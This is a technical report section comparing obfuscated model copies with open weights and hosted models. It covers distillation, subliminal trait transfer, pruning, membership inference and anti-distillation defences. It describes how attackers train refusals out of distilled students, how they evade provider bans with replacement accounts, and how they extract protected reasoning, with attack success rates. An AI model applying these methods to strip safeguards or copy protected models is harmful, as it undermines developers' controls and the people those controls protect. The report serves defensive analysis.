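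A student model trained on a teacher model's answers can pick up traits of the teacher that seem unrelated to those answers. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers tell a teacher that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and train a student on the rest. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher and never sees the instruction about owls. After training, it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

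Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, report that Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the shared starting point. A simplified version of the argument takes only a few lines. Let the student have weights θ, and let the teacher have weights θ + v, where v is the small change that gave it the trait. For an input x, let g be the list of numbers that says how much the output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·v. A training step of size η that reduces the squared error moves the student's weights by about η(g·v)g, and the part of this movement in the teacher's direction is proportional to

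η(g·v)g · v = η(g·v)²

This can't be negative, whatever x is. Training on lists of numbers therefore moves the student towards the teacher, including its trait, or at worst leaves it no closer. If the student starts from different weights, v no longer describes the difference between the two models, and the argument fails.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common shortcut that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. They found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. A student trained on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the system prompt was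 the same as in training, but in 12.9 per cent when it was empty. The rate before training was 8.9 per cent.

Feng and colleagues dispute that the effect is an artifact. They trained a student on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named the cat 3 per cent of the time when they trained all its weights, and 87 per cent of the time when they trained a rank-1 correction. But penalties that kept the student close to its starting weights also strengthened the effect, as did more data. They conclude that any method that limits how far the student's weights move can help the trait pass to the student. Tang and colleagues also observed the effect in a small model when they trained all its weights.

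Most thieves train a student from a different base model than the teacher's, which usually makes the teacher's biases much less likely to transfer strongly. Tang and colleagues compared students trained on numbers from biased teachers with control students trained on numbers from unbiased ones. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97 per cent of the students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control did, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and a different order of training data, the share fell to 19 per cent and the median increase among those students to 0.8 points.

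When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, they picked up the preference with less training, and sharing the teacher's base model gave them no consistent advantage. An obfuscated copy that output all its logits might therefore pass on more of a model's hidden preferences than a text-only interface would. A developer who adapts a public model is also more exposed than one who trains from scratch, because a thief can start from the same public weights.

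Most of this work concerns harmless preferences, but *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites studies in which harmful behaviour passed to student models in a similar way. A preference is easier to transfer than a skill, since the student can already write about owls and only has to favour them. As noted earlier, Anthropic claims that harmless answers can improve restricted skills too.

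## What weights allow that queries do not

Someone who distils a model has the weights of the resulting student model, so they can retrain it, shrink it and read its internals. An obfuscator should prevent them from doing any of this to the original. But the student is a different model, so distillation restores only some of what white-box access to the original would allow.

Suppose an obfuscator meets the virtual black-box standard, so that the obfuscated copy reveals no more about the original model than queries do. Examining a student model trained on the answers to those queries can't reveal anything more about the original either, because the attacker computes the student from those answers.

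### Retraining and refusals

Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the model's errors. Someone with open weights can calculate those effects and save the new weights, but someone with an obfuscated copy can do neither. They can still adapt the copy's output without changing its weights, for example by adding instructions and worked examples to every prompt, or running it several times and keeping the best answer.

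Distillation allows retraining, but only of the student model. A law firm could train a student on the copy's answers and then on its own contracts, but it would start from a weaker model. It would also lose anything in the original's weights that the answers don't reveal, such as the suppressed abilities that retraining quickly restored in the unlearning experiments described earlier.

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add separate filters that check prompts and answers. Anyone who runs open weights can leave out the filters and train the refusals away. If the developer instead combines the model and the filters into one program and then obfuscates it, refusing is part of the function that the program computes, and whoever holds the copy can't edit it out. However, any wording that already gets past the safeguards will also work on the copy.

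A student model trained on the obfuscated copy's answers is an ordinary model, so its owner can train it freely and remove any refusals it learned from the copy. An attacker can therefore get an unrestricted model despite the obfuscation, but probably not one as capable as the original. Where the copy refused to answer, the student's abilities have to come from its base model or from what it learned from the copy's other answers.

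### Pruned models have a head start

Someone with open weights can also make a model smaller and cheaper to run. The simplest way is to store each weight with fewer bits. They can also prune the model by removing the neurons, attention heads or layers that contribute least.

Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, pruned NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 from 15.6 billion parameters to about 8 billion. They ran 1,024 text samples through the model, measured how strongly each neuron and attention head responded, and removed those that responded least. They then trained the pruned model to match the full model's probabilities, which restored performance lost in pruning.

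Repairing the pruned model took 94 billion tokens. NVIDIA had trained an earlier model of similar size, Nemotron-3 8B, from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens, forty times as many. The pruned model scored 63.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the earlier model scored 54.7. The repair also required running the teacher, which reduced the saving in operations to a factor of about 25.

This comparison makes pruning look better than it is, because Nemotron-3 was from an older generation and the comparison leaves out the 8 trillion tokens NVIDIA had already used to train the large model. Muralidharan and colleagues put the overall saving at only a factor of 1.8 for a family of three models with 15, 8 and 4 billion parameters, since someone still has to train the largest one. A thief who has stolen its weights can skip that training.

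Pruning a model needs less training than starting a student from random weights, because the pruned model keeps much of what the original learned. Muralidharan and colleagues compared the two starting points after the same 1.8 billion tokens of training. The pruned model's average loss on new text was 2.05, which is the uncertainty of choosing among about 8 equally likely tokens. The model that started from random weights had a loss of 3.95, equivalent to about 52 tokens.

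They also trained 4-billion-parameter models in several ways, using the same amount of compute each time. The distilled models trained on fewer tokens because running the teacher used part of that compute.

| Starting weights | Training | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ordinary | 150 billion | 46.2 | 24.4 |
| Pruned from the 15-billion model | ordinary | 150 billion | 50.9 | 24.6 |
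| Pruned from the 15-billion model | distillation | 100 billion | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| Pruned from the 8-billion model | distillation | 100 billion | 52.0 | 42.5 |

On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, nearly all the improvement came from the pruned weights. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25, the models did better than chance only with distillation. The table doesn't include a student trained by distillation from random weights, which is the situation of an attacker with an obfuscated copy and no base model.

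*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) later applied the same recipe to Llama 3.1 8B, reducing it to about 4 billion parameters. According to *UniComp* (2026), the distillation used 94 billion tokens, after a "teacher correction" phase that used another 100 billion. *UniComp* estimates that the whole process would take 120 to 140 hours on about 256 GPUs.

An obfuscated copy has no visible neurons to remove, but an attacker could still use distillation, the second half of the recipe. Muralidharan and colleagues found that matching the teacher's output probabilities was enough unless they had removed many layers, when matching its internal states also helped. If the copy returns full logits, an attacker can train a student on them, starting from an open model of the right size or a pruned larger one. Distillation restores most of this power if a good open model exists.

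### Reading a model's activations

Someone with a model's weights can record its activations, the numbers its neurons output while it processes a text, and can change them during a run. Perfect obfuscation prevents both. Researchers often find that a weighted sum of activations tracks some feature of the input, such as whether the text is in French. Changing the activations to push the model towards a feature is called steering.

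Distillation gives the attacker the student's activations rather than the original model's. Those are enough for someone who wants a model they can steer. They are much less useful to an auditor who wants to know how the original reaches its answers, because the student may reach the same answers in another way.

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, shows that activations can make a problem easy that is hard to solve from answers alone. The paper uses "distillation" in an unusual sense, in which the algorithm receives the teacher itself, weights included. An algorithm A distils a class of source models F into a class of target models G if, for every f in F and every distribution of inputs,

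Pr[error(A(S, f)) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

Here S is a random sample of inputs and error(g) is the probability that g gives a different answer from f on a new input. In ordinary learning theory, the algorithm receives only f's answers on S. If F and G are the same class, A can return f, so the definition is useful when the target models are simpler or easier to read.

Some functions can be learned from queries alone, without the weights. A k-junta is a function of d bits that depends on only k of them. Computer scientists believe that learning one from noisy random examples takes at least about d^k steps, which is 10³⁰ for 10 relevant bits out of 1,000. Someone who can choose the inputs needs far fewer steps. They take two inputs with different outputs, change half the differing bits in one of them, and see whether its output changes. About ten such halvings isolate one relevant bit. Once they have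 found all ten, they can learn the function by trying all 1,024 settings of those bits.

Decision trees are harder. Finding a small tree that matches a network's function is NP-hard, both from random examples and from queries. Boix-Adserà gets around this by assuming that the network represents the tree's intermediate steps linearly. Write φ(x) for the list of all the network's activations on input x. For every path that starts at the top of the tree, there must be a list of coefficients w, of limited size, such that

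w·φ(x) = 1 if x meets every condition on the path, and 0 otherwise.

The algorithm builds possible paths one condition at a time, for example "x₅ = 1" and then "x₅ = 1 and x₁₂ = 0". After each addition, it uses sample inputs to test whether any w fits, and abandons the path if none does. It then assembles the tree from the paths that remain.

With 100 input bits, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ sets of ten conditions. But a tree ten levels deep has at most 1,023 branching points, each with about 200 possible next conditions, so the algorithm needs roughly 200,000 tests if only the tree's own paths pass the test. Someone limited to queries can't run these tests because they see only the tree's final answer, not which conditions the input met along the way.

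Boix-Adserà proves that the algorithm runs in polynomial time when the inputs are uniformly random. For other distributions, its running time may grow exponentially with the tree's depth. The algorithm also worked in experiments on networks trained to compute decision trees.

A thief wouldn't necessarily need the weights to copy the function. The algorithm by Kushilevitz and Mansour mentioned earlier can approximately copy a decision tree from queries alone, at least on uniformly random inputs. The copy works, but it isn't a small tree that a person could read. In this case, the activations add an explanation of how the function works.

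### Was this record in the training data?

A membership inference attack tests whether a model was trained on a particular record, such as a patient's file or a newspaper article. Models tend to have a lower loss on records they were trained on, and an attacker can calculate the loss from the model's output probabilities. Researchers disagree about how much more an attacker could learn from the weights.

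Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argued that they add nothing. They assumed that training produces the weights θ with a probability proportional to

exp(−L(θ)/T)

where L(θ) is the total loss on the training records and T measures how random the training is. Adding a record z to the data multiplies this by exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T), where ℓ(θ, z) is the loss on z, apart from a constant that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. So the loss on z is all the attacker needs to know about θ. If z was as likely as not to be in the data, and the attacker knows the other training records, then

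P(z was in the data) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(τ − ℓ(θ, z))/T))

where τ is the typical loss on z of models that weren't trained on it. If T is 1, τ is 2 and this model's loss is 0.5, the probability is about 82 per cent.

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) showed in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that the assumption fails for stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training networks in small steps on random batches of data. In practice the steps don't shrink to zero, so the final weights also depend on the slope and curvature of the loss around them, which an attacker needs the weights to calculate. Their attack estimates how far a record would have moved the weights, and whether it would have moved them in the same direction as the rest of the data.

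They measured success by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random training record above a random outside record. Guessing gives 0.5. On shopping records, their attack reached 0.703, and the best attack without weights reached 0.644. With both attacks limited to wrongly flagging one outside record in a hundred, theirs found 13.7 per cent of the training records and the other found 4.7 per cent. Their attack led by much less on pictures of clothes and did worse than the best attack without weights on handwritten digits.

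These networks had at most 32 hidden neurons, and the attacker had to know every other training record. That knowledge doesn't seem to explain the weight-based attack's advantage, because on a smaller set of shopping records it reached 0.791, while a query-based attack with the same knowledge reached 0.737.

Evidence from language models is mixed. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, tested an attack that nudges the weights away from a candidate text and measures how the model's internal response changes. On three models with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters, its AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00, while the best of six competing attacks scored between 0.82 and 0.90. But they had fine-tuned the models to memorise the training records, and the records outside the training set were either facts from after the models' original training or questions paired with wrong answers, so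 the attack may partly have been distinguishing familiar facts from new or false ones.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) reports an attack that used only a model's written output and matched or beat leading white-box attacks. Working from text alone matters because many commercial services don't return the scores that the 2019 argument relies on, as *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) points out. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) instead estimates the probabilities by sampling many continuations, which works on recent proprietary models but takes many queries. *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) still describes query-based attacks as nearly as effective as white-box ones.

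Suri and colleagues are right that the 2019 proof doesn't cover networks trained in the usual way, but nobody has shown that access to the weights makes a large difference for big language models under realistic conditions. Obfuscation would stop attacks that need gradients, but not query-based ones, which already work.

### What else the weights reveal about training

Weights reveal more when the attacker also has the base model the developer started from. Fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that reduce the loss on the new data, so the difference between the two models' weights contains information about that data. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, used this difference to find a substitute for secret fine-tuning data. They had the fine-tuned model label a large collection of Wikipedia passages, then selected passages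 that, when trained on together, would move the base model's weights most directly towards the fine-tuned weights.

A model trained on 1,000 of these passages sorted news stories into four topics with 80 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was 66 per cent with 1,000 random passages, also labelled by the fine-tuned model, and 88 per cent with the real data. Training on the random passages is ordinary distillation, which needs only query access, so access to the weights added about 14 percentage points here. An attacker without the weights could probably close some of that gap with more queries.

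*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same difference to estimate what share of a developer's fine-tuning data each kind of text made up. The average error per share was 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, both small, older models. Assuming equal shares gave an error of 0.154, and adding up membership inference results gave 0.063 for BERT and 0.141 for GPT-2.

*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) tries to rebuild the training inputs from the model's gradients and the change in its weights. Morris and colleagues say earlier methods of this kind don't work for text, because tokens can't be adjusted in small steps.

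Perfect obfuscation stops all these methods, because the attacker has no fine-tuned weights to compare with the base model's. Distilling the model into a student doesn't get around this, because comparing the student's weights with those of its own base model reveals the teacher's answers, which the attacker already has.

Open weights also reveal the model's architecture, since nobody could run the file without knowing how the layers fit together. Researchers have used queries to find the hidden width of some hosted models, but not the full design. An obfuscated copy would also hide the design, although its size and speed would reveal an upper limit on the model's size. A thief who copies the model by distillation can choose any architecture for the student and rarely needs to know the teacher's.

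Training methods are hard to recover even from open weights. The attack by Suri and colleagues requires the attacker to already know the learning rate and other training settings. Morris and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which optimiser the developer used and for how many steps. So a developer who publishes weights can still keep most of its methods secret, and obfuscation adds little protection for those methods.

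### The price of doing without the weights

Downloading open weights gives someone the whole model, while an attacker with an obfuscated copy has to find a base model, pay for computing and accept a loss of quality.

The compute an attacker needs depends most on whether a suitable open base model is available. Suppose one exists that is the same size as the trillion-parameter teacher from the earlier estimate. If the copy runs as fast as the original, generating 20 billion tokens and training the student on them takes about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, or 0.13 per cent of what it took to train the teacher. Reinforcement learning could add a lot to this. Without a suitable base model, the attacker has to train one, which could take nearly as much compute as training the teacher did.

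The loss of quality is harder to estimate, because nobody has published a measurement for a frontier model. Some of it comes from making the student smaller, and people who have the weights also lose quality when they shrink the model. The pruned 8-billion-parameter model scored 63.8 on MMLU, compared with 66.6 for the original. The rest depends on how far the base model lags behind the teacher and how much of that gap training on the teacher's answers can close. Hiding the weights therefore protects a developer most when its model is far ahead of the best open-weight model, and protects it less each time someone releases a better one.

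## An obfuscated copy compared with a hosted model

A developer can keep a model's weights secret without an obfuscator by hosting the model, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do with their most capable models. Customers then have only query access, and virtual black-box obfuscation could at best limit them to the same. Hosting also lets the developer control who sends queries and how many, which it can't do once it hands out a copy, however good the obfuscation is.

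### Why a local copy can't ration its answers

Suppose each customer has paid for 1,000 answers. A host keeps a tally for each account and stops at 1,000. On the customer's own machine, the program would have to keep the tally in its saved state. Write s for this state, x for the prompt and y for the answer. One run of the program P is then

(y, s′) = P(x, s)

where s′ is the new state, with the tally one higher. The customer can save the starting state s₀ and restore it before each prompt. Every run is then P(x, s₀), and the tally never gets past one. Encrypting the state doesn't prevent this, because the customer doesn't need to read or change s₀. Obfuscating P doesn't prevent it either, since P works exactly as the developer intended every time. The customer can also duplicate the file and run as many copies as their hardware allows.

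An expiry date fails in much the same way. The program gets the time from the customer's computer, and the customer can set the clock back. If the program requires a time stamp signed by the developer, the customer can keep supplying an old one.

Enforcing a usage cap requires keeping the count where the customer can't reset it. In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum proposed "one-time programs", which run on a single input and then stop working. These programs need simple tamper-proof hardware, a memory device that gives out one of two stored keys and destroys the other. Software alone can't enforce the limit, because anyone can copy it before running it.

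A cap on queries limits distillation, because a student model's capabilities depend partly on how many answers it learns from. A host can also compare requests from different accounts, close the accounts that seem to belong to a distillation campaign, and repair the model when someone finds a weakness. None of this is possible with an obfuscated copy. Whoever has the file can pass it on, and the developer can't recall it.

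### What providers have achieved with these controls

Early evidence suggests that new defences have cut the data distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026). The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that this estimate is based on the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted. The figure therefore covers protected reasoning and doesn't show a similar fall in ordinary answers, which distillers can also use for training.

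The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic restricts how reasoning data moves between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and penalises persistent offenders with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a French news report, adds that Anthropic combines signals from many accounts, because a single request can look normal even when it is part of an extraction campaign. Anthropic sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after a campaign begins.

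Bans make a campaign harder but don't necessarily end it. In February, Anthropic acknowledged that a new account replaces each banned one, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026). One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests.

The defences also cost Anthropic money and inconvenience its honest customers. The company says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic, each trillion worth $10 million at the price assumed earlier of $10 per million tokens. Anthropic puts the classifier's false positive rate below 0.1 per cent. If that is a rate per request, a business that sends 10,000 legitimate requests a day could have up to ten blocked. It might also have to pay for them. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de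 ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September.

OpenAI reported results on 20 November from an internal test in which automated attackers adapted to the model's responses. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable. The results combine six attacking models, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*. OpenAI trained the new models to refuse such requests, added classifiers that check prompts and outputs, and limited the reuse of reasoning across sessions, models and organisations.

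Both companies measured their own defences, and no outsider has audited the results. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so its figures would look better if distillers used a method it doesn't recognise. KultureGeek notes that distillers may have moved to other providers, and Clubic reports that Anthropic doesn't know how long its defences will hold. OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards together, so its test doesn't show how much each contributed. Determined human attackers might also find methods that the six AI models in the test missed.

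Even so, the OpenAI results show why it is useful to be able to repair a model after release. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI is also applying some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI had distributed that model as an obfuscated copy with the same weaknesses, the old attacks would still work for anyone who kept the file.

A low success rate also protects a hosted model better than a local copy. Suppose each attempt has an independent 0.9 per cent chance of extracting some reasoning. Someone who makes 500 attempts then has about a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A host may notice the failures and close the account long before that, but nobody is watching a local copy. (Real attempts aren't independent, and a prompt that always fails won't work on the five-hundredth try. But someone with a local copy can keep changing the prompt.)

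### Defences that could go inside the program

Before obfuscating a program, a developer can build in some restrictions on reasoning data, as it can with refusals and filters, because these restrictions don't depend on a host's records. IT之家 reports that OpenAI links the protected reasoning of its newest models to the conversation that produced it, and that if someone changes an earlier message, the interface discards the reasoning that followed. An obfuscated program could do the same by encrypting its reasoning with a key hidden inside the program, attaching a tag calculated from the conversation, and later rejecting the reasoning if the tag no longer matched the conversation. The developer could put a different key in each customer's copy so that one customer's copy couldn't decrypt another's reasoning.

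To withhold a model's reasoning, a developer has to obfuscate the whole loop that produces an answer. This can require a lot of extra computation if the obfuscator works on circuits, because a circuit does the same amount of work for every input. If reasoning averages 2,000 tokens but may run to 32,000, the circuit has to do sixteen times the average work for every prompt, however simple. Splitting the program into steps that can stop early would avoid most of this waste, but the running time would then reveal how long the reasoning was. A developer might accept that, since hosted services already reveal the reasoning's length through their bills.

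It isn't clear how much a developer gains by withholding reasoning. In OpenAI's study, described earlier, students with the exact reasoning did better in some conditions and worse in others. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that most tests of defences stop too soon, because they usually measure the student straight after distillation, whereas a real attacker would go on to train it with reinforcement learning. Some defences that seemed effective failed after this extra training.

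Javaheri and colleagues also attacked closed commercial models, using only data that customers can easily get. The student models' reasoning improved as much as it would have with more sophisticated attacks that extract the full hidden traces. They conclude that a defence probably won't work if it leaks enough information to reconstruct the reasoning approximately. A reasoning summary might leak that much. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports separate experiments in which student models trained on commercial models' summaries became meaningfully more capable.

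These results suggest that an obfuscated program should return neither the reasoning nor a summary of it. Customers would lose an explanation that many want, and an attacker could still use the final answers to grade a student model's own attempts. Javaheri and colleagues think defences that work on batches of answers could be more effective than those that work on one answer at a time. If such a defence needs a record of earlier requests, it will work only on a hosted model.

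### Changing answers to make them less useful for training

A developer can also alter the visible text so that a student learns less from it. Research on such "antidistillation" methods usually starts by estimating the training value of each reply. Let L be the student's loss on the task the attacker cares about, and let q(y | x) be the student's probability of writing reply y to prompt x. Allouah and colleagues give the value of a reply as

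v(x, y) = −∇L · ∇log q(y | x)

where ∇ means the list of slopes with respect to the student's weights. A small training step on the reply moves the weights along ∇log q. If v is positive, that step reduces L and improves the student at the task.

The developer wants to release replies with low values without changing the model too much. If p is the original model's distribution, the best way to do this is to release

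p_rel(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · exp(−λ·v(x, y))

where a larger λ gives more protection and distorts the answers more. For example, suppose the model is equally likely to write two replies whose values are 1 and 0. With λ = 1, it writes the more instructive one only 27 per cent of the time.

Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and co-authors introduced in 2025, approximates this rule one token at a time. The developer doesn't know which student the attacker will use, so it uses a small proxy model instead. It estimates the slope for each possible token by comparing the proxy's probabilities under slightly different weights, rather than calculating every slope directly. The sampler then favours tokens that are more likely under the weights that do worse at the task.

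DOGe, which Li and co-authors proposed in the same year, changes the teacher. They retrain only its final layer to maximize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's output distribution and a proxy student's. The new weights replace the old ones, so each token takes no longer to produce. This would suit an obfuscated copy, because the program wouldn't get any bigger. To use antidistillation sampling, the developer would have to obfuscate its proxy model along with the teacher and run both for every token.

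Allouah and colleagues point out that neither method's authors tested it against a student that adapts to the defence. Their own analysis treats the problem as a game with the objective

min over p_rel, max over p_eff, of the average of v(x, y)

The developer chooses the released distribution p_rel, which must stay within a distance ε of p. The attacker then chooses p_eff, the mixture of replies the student effectively trains on, which must stay within a distance ρ of p_rel. The attacker can't invent replies but can give the useful ones more weight. The best choice is

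p_eff(y | x) ∝ p_rel(y | x) · exp(η·v(x, y))

where a larger ρ allows a larger η. Substituting the developer's best choice for p_rel gives

p_eff(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · exp((η − λ)·v(x, y))

If the attacker estimates the same values as the developer and has enough replies to set η = λ, the reweighting cancels the defence exactly. In practice, the attacker has only a limited collection of replies. If the defence makes a useful reply ten times rarer, the attacker needs about ten times as many queries to collect it. The extra queries are a real obstacle on a metered service, but with a local copy they require only computing power.

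The experiments used two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH. The adaptive student estimated the value of each worked solution and gave useful ones more weight in training than useless ones, such as a reply that broke down into repeating the word "raiding". Against the best existing defences, its accuracy was about 50 per cent higher in relative terms than if it had weighted every solution equally, which would turn a score of 30 into 45. The attacker made no new queries, so Allouah and colleagues treat the result as a lower limit on what leaks.

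They also propose a cheaper defence. It uses log p − log q as the value of a reply, so a reply counts as instructive if the teacher finds it likely and a proxy student doesn't. The release rule then becomes

p_rel ∝ p^(1−λ) · q^λ

which mixes the teacher's probabilities with the proxy's. Suppose the teacher gives the next step of a proof a probability of 0.9 and a different step 0.1, and the proxy has these the other way round. With λ = 1/4, the system writes the teacher's preferred step only 75 per cent of the time. The student sees less of what it doesn't know, but users also see it less often, and if the other step is a mistake, they get more mistakes.

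On GSM8K, this defence made the teacher take about 1.6 times as long to run, compared with 2.9 times for the best earlier method. The earlier methods' advantage in protection shrank considerably once the student adapted. Allouah and colleagues conclude that strong distillation remains hard to stop.

### Nine defences in one test

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine simpler defences in March. The teacher was Qwen3-14B with its separate thinking mode switched off, so any working appeared in the reply. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Jiang fine-tuned on replies to 10,000 prompts about mathematics, programming and general tasks. The defences were three strengths of paraphrasing, three rates of replacing correct replies with plausible wrong ones, two length limits, and the removal of all reasoning. The table shows the strongest setting of each kind.

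| Defence | Student: mathematics | Student: coding | Student: conversation, out of 10 | Teacher: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | about 72% |
| 30% wrong replies | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | about 60% |
| Replies cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | about 68% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

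The last column scores the teacher's replies after the defence has altered them, so it shows what honest users lose. Most of the defences harmed the teacher's mathematics more than the student's. When 30 per cent of replies were wrong, the teacher's score fell by about 18 points and the student's by about one. (The approximate figures are calculated from the relative losses that Jiang reports.)

Only the removal of reasoning made a large difference to the student, and only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that coding was unaffected because a program already contains the logic of its solution. The student's gain in coding means little, since it was only four more problems out of 164.

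The mathematics result needs some caution. The teacher's own score fell from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent when its working was removed, but removing the working can't make a correct final answer wrong. Either the procedure also removed or damaged many of the answers, or the scoring failed to recognise them. If the procedure damaged the answers, the student trained on poor examples, and the test exaggerates the protection from withholding reasoning. A hosted reasoning model can hide its reasoning and still give a correct answer with a short explanation, so its users lose much less than the table implies.

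A real attacker would also avoid a score as low as 31.4 per cent. Jiang reports that the student with that score became substantially worse at mathematics during training, apparently because the bare answers taught it to skip steps. An attacker who noticed would leave those answers out of fine-tuning. Jiang's attacker didn't filter the replies or continue with reinforcement learning. But the teacher and student came from the same model family, which may have made distillation easier.

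Jiang attributes the general failure to users and students needing the same thing, a good answer to the prompt. A correct solution stays correct when paraphrased, so a student can still learn from it. Adding errors makes the answer worse for both, and may hurt an attacker who can check answers less than a user who can't. What users and students need differs mainly in reasoning, which many users can do without. It also differs in quantity. A programmer may need a few hundred answers a month while a distiller needs millions, but a defence that handles one answer at a time can't tell them apart.

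### A copy that answers only signed prompts

A developer could regain control over how many prompts the model answers by obfuscating a program that answers only prompts the developer has digitally signed. This design is the report's own.

The developer creates a secret signing key, which it keeps, and a matching public key vk, which it builds into the program. Let f be the model, with its random choices fixed so that each prompt has one answer. The program takes a prompt x and a signature σ:

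P(x, σ) = f(x) if σ is a valid signature of x, and "refused" otherwise

The developer obfuscates P and hands out O(P). A customer who wants an answer sends the prompt to the developer, which adds one to the customer's query count and returns a signature. The customer then runs O(P) on their own machine. This reverses the earlier signature backdoor, because a valid signature now unlocks the model's ordinary behaviour.

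Suppose the obfuscation meets the virtual black-box standard, even against attackers who already have some signatures. Anything they can work out from O(P) they could then also work out by querying P. Say they have signatures for q prompts, x₁ to x_q. A query about any other prompt gets "refused" unless it comes with a forged signature, and a secure signature scheme makes forgery infeasible. We can therefore replace the answer to every such query with "refused", and the result changes with only negligible probability. What remains is

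vk, f(x₁), …, f(x_q)

and an attacker can learn only what follows from these.

The query limit therefore restricts the obfuscated copy's user to prompts the developer has signed, just as a hosted model's customer can learn only from prompts the host has answered.

The assumption about the obfuscator is strong, since virtual black-box obfuscation with side information is impossible for a large class of circuits. Indistinguishability obfuscation wouldn't be enough by itself, for the same reason that it was too weak to hide the signature backdoor. If two models agree on every prompt that has been signed but differ on some other prompt, the programs containing them compute different functions, because that other prompt also has a valid signature, even though nobody can find the signature without the signing key.

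The developer must also ensure that each signature produces only one reply. If customers could supply their own random numbers, they could rerun one signed prompt to collect thousands of different replies. The program can prevent this by calculating its random numbers from the prompt with a secret pseudorandom function. A customer who wants a second reply would then need a signature on the same prompt with a new serial number. The signature should also cover a maximum length for the prompt and the reply, because one long prompt could contain a hundred questions.

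This design makes customers depend on the developer's server again, because the developer can't sign prompts that customers haven't written yet. Selling customers 1,000 signed serial numbers in advance, each valid for any one prompt, wouldn't solve this. A customer could use the first number for every prompt, and the program couldn't detect the reuse for the same reason that it can't keep a tally. So the signature has to cover the prompt itself. An AI agent that takes 50 steps, with new results from its tools at each step, would need 50 signatures. If the developer's server went offline, the copy couldn't answer any new prompts.

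The developer avoids most of the computing that hosting requires, because signing a prompt takes far less work than running a large model. The design could also give customers more privacy, because they could send only a hash of each prompt, a short fingerprint from which nobody could feasibly reconstruct a long, unpredictable text. The developer could still count prompts and stop signing for a customer, but it couldn't look for suspicious prompts without requiring customers to reveal them. If someone stole the signing key, every copy already handed out would become permanently unmetered.

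### Slowness as a price

Without signatures, a query requires only the computing needed to run the copy, which could be a lot if obfuscation makes the program much slower.

Assume that running the original model costs $1 per million tokens in computing. (This is the holder's own cost, so it is lower than the $10 assumed earlier for buying tokens from a provider.) A distiller who wants 2 × 10¹¹ tokens, which is within Lambert's estimate for the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February, would pay

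(2 × 10¹¹ / 10⁶) × $1 = $200,000

for a copy that runs at full speed. If obfuscation makes the program 1,000 times slower, the cost rises to $200 million. That would deter many companies, though one that needed only 20 billion tokens would still pay just $20 million.

The same factor applies to every query an honest user makes. Someone who uses 10 million tokens a month would pay $10,000 instead of $10, while a hosted model would cost them $100. If the original writes 50 tokens a second, the slowed copy needs 20 seconds for each token, so a 500-token answer takes almost three hours. The delay matters less to a distiller, who can run many prompts in parallel and collect the results later.

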